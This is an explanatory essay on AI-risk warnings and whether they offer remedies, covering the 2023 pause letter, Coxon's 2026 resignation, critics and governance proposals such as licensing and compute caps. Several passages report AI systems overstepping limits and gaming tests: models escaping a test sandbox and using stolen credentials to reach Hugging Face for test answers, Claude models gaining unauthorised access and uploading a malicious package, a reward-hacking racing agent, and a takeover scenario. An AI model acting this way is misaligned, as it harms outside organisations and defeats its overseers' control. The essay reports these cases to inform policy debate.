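# Warnings about AI risk without remedies, and what an adequate governance mechanism must achieve

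## What counts as a warning, a remedy and a governance mechanism?

Warnings about AI risk are public claims that developing artificial intelligence may cause grave harm, made to change what people do. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good all raised the possibility that humans could lose control of machines. Since 2023 the warnings have become frequent and prominent. Many now come from people who build the technology, including chief executives of the leading companies, and some are warnings of possible human extinction.

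Critics often object that people who warn of an AI catastrophe don't say what should be done, who should do it or how anyone would enforce it. Whether this "no-remedy critique" is fair depends partly on what counts as a remedy. "Slow down", "no large training run without a licence" and a plan for inspectors who can shut a data centre are all answers to what should be done, but they differ greatly in how much they specify.

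### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The models are general-purpose, so a single model can write prose and software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, while older AI programs usually did one job.

A model learns this behaviour during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the process. Developers pass very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. After enough rounds, the weights capture patterns that no programmer put there, and even the developers understand the inner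 workings poorly. Further training then refines the model for particular tasks. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Part of that money pays for compute, the computing power that developers need to train, test and run a model. People measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. In an invented example, a company that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 10,000 × 90 × 24, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the whole run comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations, a 3 followed by 25 zeros. A regulator could set a number like that as a legal limit on the size of a training run. But the compute used in training is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer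 before it answers, so two models with equally large initial runs can differ a good deal in ability.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose organisers add that many leading AI companies openly aim to build such a system within the coming decade. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier definition, which requires performance far above the human level in virtually every domain of interest.

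That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about AGI's arrival around the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

The usual account of how superintelligence might come quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. A better model helps design a better successor, which completes the next round of research sooner. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

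Parts of the loop already exist. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. People still had a place in that process, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects it to shrink. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The fear is mainly that if each generation arrives sooner than the last, people may have no time to examine one model before the next is at work.

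### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. Criminals already use it for fraud and blackmail, but the catastrophic cases involve weapons or very large cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is still unclear how much the need for materials and equipment holds novices back.

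Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately and that unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow. Under that definition, people might still be able to regain control.

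The severe version requires three conditions at once. The system must be able to undermine oversight, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it can do damage, for instance with access to an energy grid or a cloud computing platform. Researchers call this tendency misalignment, which means that a system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended.

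Two small cases show that ordinary training can accidentally produce misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The feedback was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal from it. In the second case, which Brookings describes, the feedback was at fault. Developers rewarded an agent in a computer racing game for points, and it went in circles collecting them instead of trying to win the race.

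Neither agent could hurt anybody, and people disagree about how far such failures carry over to powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, so the episode does not meet the stricter definition.

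Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

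### Five steps from warning to adoption

In public debate, people tend to conflate five things: a warning, a goal, a rule, a mechanism and its adoption. A warning is a claim about harm. A goal gives a direction, such as "slow down". A rule tells particular people what they must or must not do, precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether they had broken it. For example, "no training run above this size without a licence" becomes a rule once someone specifies the size. A governance mechanism is the working arrangement around the rule, which sets out who must do what, who checks, and what happens if someone does not comply. Adoption happens when people with the authority to bind the parties put the arrangement into force. "Remedy" is a broader term for any proposed action against the harm, from a general goal to a detailed rule, so a person can offer a remedy without proposing a mechanism.

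The best-known open letter on the subject shows all five. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. It warned that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether to automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether to risk the "loss of control of our civilization".

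The signatories wanted to step back from that race towards ever larger and less predictable models, and said expressly that they did not want to halt AI development in general. People often confuse goals of different strengths. A prohibition forbids a kind of system, perhaps indefinitely. A pause stops some activity for a time. Pacing deliberately limits how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them.

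The signatories followed this goal with something close to a rule: all AI laboratories should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This has an addressee, a forbidden act and a minimum duration, but the threshold is less definite because the letter gives no measure of "powerful". A laboratory planning a new model in April 2023 could have compared its intended compute with GPT-4's, if it knew that figure, or compared test scores after at least some of the training had taken place. A limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training would have let the laboratory check in advance, but it would have measured the size of the training run instead of the system's ability.

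The letter also contains parts of a governance mechanism. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. For the longer term, the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm. They did not name a body to inspect laboratories during the six months, or say what its inspectors would examine or what would happen to a company that kept training. The institute published a separate paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, three weeks after the letter.

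Any mechanism includes verification and triggers. Verification is how parties that do not trust each other can check that everyone is following a rule. The signatories called for a "verifiable" pause, but someone would still have had to work out how to verify it. A trigger is the observation or event that starts, tightens or lifts a restriction. OpenAI had earlier written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the compute they used. The signatories answered, "That point is now." Their pause therefore had a start and a minimum length, but no test for when it should end. They also offered the general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. To turn this principle into a trigger, someone would have to decide whose confidence counts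 and what evidence would justify it.

Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted that no moratorium was in place more than two months after the letter. A proposal can fail to be adopted for reasons unrelated to the quality of the warning or the drafting of the rule. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the ground that "the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported. Someone could make that claim about a rival's behavior while accepting everything in the 2023 warning.

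Adoption also comes in degrees. A company can bind itself with a public promise, but it can later rewrite that promise. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary, though a small number of jurisdictions are beginning to turn some of the practices into legal duties. Some of that lawmaking happens in US states, as the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows. An international agreement needs governments to consent to it and then carry it out.

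### The warnings by date

- 22 March 2023: In the pause letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories called for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 30 May 2023: More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which, in the text given by the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranks the reduction of extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
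- October 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence, for which the Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 70,000 signatures, is a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.
- 28 July 2026: In Pacing the Frontier, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, without, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, asking for a stop or a pause.
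- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", and that reached more than 100 million people overnight according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

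## What do critics say the warnings leave out?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data. The South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) quotes most of his thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both would soon have systems that could "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He said that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who spoke soberly to the press had told him in private that they were afraid. He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had understood but kept going because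 they trusted nobody else to build such systems first.

The thread had 115 million views a day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million the day after that. Researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before, but this time senior employees still at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, as Nolan reported.

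CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, wrongly gave Hubinger's figure as under 10% instead of over 10%. It also reported his follow-up statement that present models pose little danger of this kind. The figure is one man's judgement about something that has never happened. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that plenty of serious researchers would put it far lower, some near zero.

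Two days after the post, Emily Forlini criticized it in *Fortune* for offering no remedy (*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026). A friend had asked her what anyone was supposed to do about the coming AI apocalypse, and Forlini could find no answer in Coxon's thread. He had not identified a project to shut down, suggested legislation, named an executive who should step down, or shared emails or screenshots of leaders ignoring a danger. Forlini quoted two other journalists who were harsher. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on anyone, because he had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

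Forlini called the issue incredibly serious and disagreed with those who thought the post had done more harm than good. She suggested that a warning with few details might make it easier for other insiders to speak, but complained that a more specific post could already have led to some change.

### What Coxon said when people asked

Forlini wrote that Coxon "doesn't say" what to do, and that his main call to action was for fellow researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Forlini is right about the call to action, but Coxon also raised two measures in the thread: an agreement between companies and, if that was not enough, a ban. He wrote that incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion in July had made "pacing agreements between US labs more viable". He added that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing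 one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon was a little more definite in interviews. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on restrictions related to recursive self-improvement, and that wider international agreements might follow, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). On ABC's *This Week* on 13 September, he welcomed a call for a slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the day before. He said he wanted "some sort of slowdown between the people building the different AIs", according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

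NPR's Huo Jingnan, asked on air what people like Coxon wanted, said they wanted government to make the companies slow down, perhaps through something like an arms control treaty between the United States and China (Pfeiffer and Jingnan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*). This fairly summarizes a common position among safety researchers, though Jingnan was describing a group and not quoting Coxon.

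These proposals state a goal but only part of a rule. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, so a restriction on recursive self-improvement that banned any AI contribution to AI research would halt most of the company's engineering. A ban on only fully automated research would allow AI to do everything except give final approval. Somebody has to set a limit between these extremes and say how to measure it. Coxon also did not say whether the temporary ban would cover only large training runs or also later refinement, how long it would last, or who would decide when to lift it.

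Coxon may not have expected anyone to ask. He told ABC that he had not been hoping for a big response, and the thread appealed directly to researchers in the laboratories, who need no explanation of what a training run is. Forlini would reply that Coxon gave a round of interviews on the day he posted, which suggests that he wanted a general audience. Coxon wrote largely for colleagues, but his thread got more than 150 million views and also reached a great many people outside the laboratories, who had no conditions at work to renegotiate.

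### Five different complaints

Critics of the post tend to combine several objections. They may say that a warning offers no evidence of wrongdoing, no explanation of how today's systems would lead to the harm, nothing for the listener to do, no rule, or no way to enforce one. A document could answer any one of these objections without answering the others. Screenshots of a reckless meeting, for example, would have satisfied Lorenz but still left Forlini's friend with nothing to do.

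Lorenz and Krietzberg mostly wanted evidence of wrongdoing, which also makes up a good part of Forlini's list. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was by far the more responsible of his two employers. If that is his view, there may be no incriminating email to leak, and critics who ask for one are treating a prediction as an accusation. But he opened by writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Readers could reasonably take that as an accusation about present conduct and ask him to support it.

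Some evidence was public anyway, and it came from the companies. On 9 September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the open internet. Gonzales reports that in one of them Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and that 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had first said that its models seemed to believe they were inside a simulation. It withdrew that claim as too strong after finding that the models had discounted signs that the internet was real. The company also thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. The assessment is good evidence that developers lose track of what their systems are doing. It does not show leaders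 disregarding a warning, which is the sort of proof Forlini had in mind, and it is far from being evidence about extinction.

Coxon's thread goes quickly from very capable systems to everyone's death, with little about what happens in between. Other people have described the steps. In the version Jingnan gave on NPR, recursive self-improvement outruns safety work, and humans lose the ability to make sure that the systems share their values. The systems then develop their own goals, secretly take control of resources and remove the humans in their way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR he thinks this becomes irreversible once AI systems are clever enough and people have trusted them with enough control over "data centers, factories, weapons". Jingnan stressed that the world is not there yet. Sceptics can dispute nearly every step, and several rest more on argument than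 on observation.

Evidence and a path to harm are reasons to believe the warning, but someone could supply both without proposing a remedy. They do affect which remedy makes sense. For example, someone who thinks the danger begins with automated research will want to limit that research, while someone who worries about unsupervised agents with hacking tools will want to take away the tools.

The other three complaints are about remedies. The most modest request is for an action the listener can take, and whether a warning offers one depends on who is listening. Coxon gave laboratory staff something to do, if only to ask for better conditions, but he gave the arts reporter nothing. Forlini noted that other people on social media filled the gap by telling the public to call their legislators.

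A caller would need something to ask for, and Forlini faulted Coxon for suggesting no new legislation. Many proposals already existed, however. The day before her article appeared, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) listed several under consideration in Congress, including the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI Guardrails Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. A month earlier, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had published 23 policy ideas on the risks of automating AI research, which Clark (2026) summarised for a wide readership in *Import AI 468*. Coxon could have named one of these proposals or explained why none of them was adequate.

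It was also easy to find a project that somebody could shut down. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release. Nolan reported this in the same article as Coxon's departure. A sentence asking OpenAI to stop that training run would have met Forlini's demand exactly, though it may not have been wise, since it would not have applied to OpenAI's rivals.

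People reacting to the thread hardly mentioned enforcement, which is odd because it is central to Coxon's own account of the problem. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger and carry on because they expect a less careful rival to carry on. A plea for restraint doesn't change that reasoning. Such people have a reason to behave differently only if they have some assurance that the rival will also stop, with a penalty if it doesn't. Scribner describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all hold back but each loses by holding back alone. The dilemma applies to countries as well as companies. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out Google DeepMind, Meta and every developer in China.

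### People who reject the warning itself

Some critics are not interested in a better remedy because they do not accept the danger. One group thinks the warnings are a sales technique. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), an article from Megyn Kelly's talk show, repeats the long-standing accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and encourage regulation that favours the largest companies. For critics who believe this, a detailed proposal makes matters worse, because they think regulation is what the companies want.

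Coxon seems to have anticipated the charge. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but it is difficult to see how he would profit from publicly calling the company irresponsible.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, can become superintelligent on their own or threaten human existence. Such an agent, Newport explains, is an ordinary program running in a loop. It sends the language model a description of its goal and situation with a request for the next step, carries out the answer, and starts again. Millions of programmers use these agents every day without anything alarming happening.

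Newport worries about a narrow class of AI systems. They have hacking tools, and their language model has lost the guardrails that would make it refuse dangerous requests. Few or no checks limit what they may execute, and they run for long periods, sometimes days, with no person watching. Newport proposes that companies stop making this type of system more powerful, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could do so at almost no cost to projected revenue. Newport also endorses a call for a consumer boycott of both companies as a good start and suggests that Congress might act next.

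Newport rejects the extinction warning but is still more precise than Coxon about what should stop. Newport's claim about cost is the weak part. Scribner points out that agents become more valuable as users give them access to email, messages and the internet, which pushes companies towards longer and less supervised runs. A rule aimed at Newport's class of systems would have to distinguish agents without guardrails, which few customers want, from agents that can work overnight, which a great many do.

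Believing the warning is therefore independent of having a remedy. Hubinger accepts a risk above 10% but offered no remedy in the post that made the number famous, while Newport accepts no such risk but has a remedy. It would be a mistake to count Newport among the critics who want a better plan from those who warn, or to treat Forlini as a sceptic.

### The objection in 2023

Criticism of warnings without remedies dates back at least to March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that week that a pause was a good idea, but that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously. Forlini took nearly the same position three years later, sympathizing with the aim but criticizing the drafting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few weeks after the letter that it lacked most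 of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He had an obvious interest, since the pause would have affected his company first, but his point was reasonable given that the letter set its threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4".

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made a similar-sounding but different argument in those weeks. They argued that the letter warned about the wrong thing. It dwelt on hypothetical future minds, they said, and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They agreed with some of the letter's remedies and had others of their own, including rules to compel transparency.

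The complaint applies better to the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023, which sets a priority but proposes no measures. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised it, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message. The policy analyst Dean Ball later criticised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence as impossible to turn into policy.

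Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI and who was one of the most famous people to warn about it in 2023, also admitted that he had no clear remedy. He had just left Google over his worries about where the technology might lead, as Bennett and Cuevas recount. In an interview with Reuters that May, he compared the problem with climate change, where anyone can recommend that people stop burning carbon. With AI, he said, it was not at all clear what people should do. He also thought the proposed pause was unrealistic.

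### What the same people had proposed

A fair test of the critique has to include more than the sentence that went viral, because most of its prominent signatories had written something longer elsewhere by mid-2024.

Besides new regulators, audits and legal liability, the pause letter asked for watermarking systems to help people tell real media from synthetic, and for public funding of safety research. The Future of Life Institute's follow-up paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, turned these into recommendations to governments and added measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models. Grimmelmann's complaint about vagueness was fair to the letter when he made it, but less fair to its organisers three weeks later.

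The criticism that the warnings offer no remedy does not fit Altman in 2023. A better criticism is that he proposed a remedy and later argued against it. The extinction statement he signed proposes nothing, but two weeks earlier he had told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. Such a licence is a rule with a sanction attached, which is more than most critics were asking for. Between the testimony and the statement, he and two colleagues at OpenAI published a note suggesting an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their systems. By May 2025, however, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous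 for America's lead.

In July 2023 the same Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". The three witnesses were Amodei and two computer scientists who had signed the pause letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Russell's testimony included a brief proposal that specified a trigger, an act and a consequence, and that reads differently after the summer of 2026. He wanted a mandatory off switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and removal from the market for systems that break the rules.

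Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil went further the same autumn in *Taking control*, a paper on policies against extinction risk. They argued that voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough and proposed three measures instead. The first was a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Most developers would work below the cap and be unaffected. The second was a single international institution, called MAGIC, to do advanced research securely under the joint control of governments. It would also have the means to halt development or deployment in an emergency. The third would shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to present positive evidence before a dangerous experiment that the risk of extinction was below an acceptable level. The plan is specific about who must do what, though many people would find it extreme or think that governments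 will never agree to it.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Russell and more than twenty others published in *Science* in May 2024, proposes specific remedies. A year earlier, Hinton had said it was unclear what people should do. The paper says governments should require developers to register their frontier systems, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also calls for outside auditors to get on-site access from the start of a model's development, including access to its inner workings, and for developers to have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. For exceptionally capable models, it says governments should be ready to license development, halt it in response to worrying capabilities, and require security that could withstand state hackers.

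The paper also addresses timing, which the pause letter had handled badly. It proposes policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such laws exist, it calls on companies to publish "if-then" commitments that specify which safety measures they will adopt if they find a particular dangerous capability. It leaves most of the work of choosing the milestones and designing the tests to regulators and further research.

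Insiders had asked for specific things too. The public letter by current and former OpenAI employees that Bennett and Hudgins discussed on PBS called on AI companies to be more open about their research and to protect whistleblowers better. Those requests are modest, and they bear directly on the demand for receipts, because employees who fear retaliation or have signed broad confidentiality agreements are unlikely to post screenshots. The warning that Forlini mentions alongside Coxon's also came with requests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the same passage, in which he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had "shared safety bars" and asked governments to make international coordination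 a top priority.

### Where the charge holds

The critique that people who warn about AI risk never say what to do is false as a claim about the whole field, and it was already false in 2023. Bengio, Russell, the Future of Life Institute, and Miotti and Wasil all published proposals that specified who should act and what they should be required to do.

The charge holds for some texts. The extinction statement contains no remedy, although one of its signatories had just asked Congress for a licensing agency. The charge also holds for the posts by Hubinger and Marks that did so much to spread Coxon's. Both men described a danger and said that nobody had a reliable way to deal with it, but neither asked for any action. This is more uncomfortable in their case than in Coxon's because both still work on the technology. The charge is about half right for Coxon, who had a goal, named the first two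 parties and mentioned a ban, but left the content of any rule to others.

Two of the five complaints hold well beyond individual posts. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 are written for legislators, regulators and company boards, and offer almost nothing to Forlini's friend. A partial answer to her question is to support one of these measures and tell a representative so, but she would first have to find out that the measures exist.

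The other is enforcement, particularly between countries. A court can fine an American company that trains a model without a licence, or order it to stop, but it is much harder to say what happens to a government that stays outside the agreement and builds the model anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime theorist of AI risk, addressed this most bluntly in an essay for *Time* in the week of the pause letter. He called for a ceiling on training compute with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The essay appalled many readers, who remembered little besides the airstrikes. That reception may help explain why warnings say so little about enforcement.

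## Must someone who warns also propose a remedy?

Forlini's complaint about Coxon assumes that anyone who warns the public about a catastrophe must also propose a remedy. People who organise warnings often reject that assumption and leave the remedy out on purpose, as the Future of Life Institute did in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. One of the statement's sharpest critics then debated the institute's president for more than an hour and a half, and each man had to defend his view in detail.

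### A prohibition in one sentence

The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers "will" build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. In a preamble, they list dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction and state their aim of creating "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

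A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when people are deciding whether to speak. Suppose 100 researchers at a company each want a slower pace, but each believes that the other 99 don't, so they all stay quiet. A public list of names can change that, even if nobody learns anything new about AI from it.

The statement drew more than 70,000 signatures, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. The institute also released a poll. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of US adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and that another 34% wanted confirmation first that people could control it. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher.)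 Only 5% favoured unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone who did not favour unregulated development, whatever their actual view.

The statement lacks the detail a rule would need. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it gives conditions for ending the restriction, but it doesn't specify where the prohibition begins, so a company could not tell which training run would be the first forbidden one. It also doesn't assign anyone to decide when a consensus is broad enough. The words "will be done safely" cover the builders' conduct as well as the state of the science, so researchers could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company would use it.

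### Ball's objection

Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, when the statement appeared. He opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that any version somebody could put into practice "would not feel nice to sign".

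In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira, Ball argued that a prohibition has to be a law, and a law has to define what it forbids. He thinks a plausible legal definition would cover systems that people want. He imagined an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasons about law and writes software better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He guessed in late 2025 that such a system would exist by about 2030, and that it need not threaten anybody. In practice, he said, lawmakers would end up drawing the line by model generation, allowing GPT-6 because GPT-5 already existed, then deciding that GPT-7 was too frightening.

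Before the prohibition could be lifted, someone would have to establish whether superintelligence is safe. Ball argues that scientists can't do this by speculating. They would have to build at least large parts of one and test it in confinement. The law would therefore have to exempt whoever does that work, which means an official project with a monopoly, probably under a group of governments. Governments already have armies and police, and Ball thought that giving them sole control of superintelligence as well sounded like "the worst possible way" to build it (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*). He told Tegmark that he fears tyranny more than losing a race to China.

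If Ball is right, people who signed the one-sentence statement might not support a law to enact it. Few would sign a proposal that "a consortium of governments should run the only superintelligence project on earth". A legislator could not infer from 70,000 signatures that any particular bill has support.

However, the need for testing may not imply the need for a monopoly. Countries have restricted human cloning without setting up an official institute to clone people. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, points out that nobody ever proves a technology safe, and that developers reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Researchers can also learn a good deal about control from weaker systems, but experts disagree about whether those lessons carry over to much stronger ones. Somebody must also eventually build the first strong system, and the statement does not specify who.

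Ball said he was bothered by the clause about waiting for proof of safety, and that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters added the clause to win over people like Ball.

### Tegmark's replies

Tegmark told Ball that the "vagueness was not a bug, but a feature". He said people agreed on some kind of ban on child pornography before experts settled how old a child is or what counts as pornography, and this agreement created the political will to settle those definitions. He had made the same argument earlier about child labour. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

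Tegmark is right that public demand for a ban often comes before a good definition of what to ban. But people had seen children working in factories, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Legislators who set the working age too low can also raise it the following year, while on Tegmark's account, lawmakers who draw the line for superintelligence too late will get no second attempt. The details are therefore more urgent for superintelligence than they were for child labour.

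Tegmark also replied that the law need not define superintelligence, because it could treat AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medicines. A drug company runs clinical trials, measures the side effects and benefits, and gives the results to independent experts who have no money at stake. If the company can't persuade them, it can't sell the drug. An "FDA for AI" would do the same for models that credible experts think could cause harm. A company would have to show that its model won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons and, if the model is very powerful, that people can control it. The government would list the unacceptable harms, and the company would define and measure them. Tegmark expects this to change what companies spend money on. He said that the leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% on safety, and that drug makers spend far more because safety is how they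 get to market first.

Ball observed that Tegmark had stopped defending a ban and started defending a licence, and he doubted that the licence would work. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade and the technical standard it meets, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent statements are for a model that can do almost anything. Tegmark thought the regulator could ask for a figure for the whole, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and leave the company to work out the parts.

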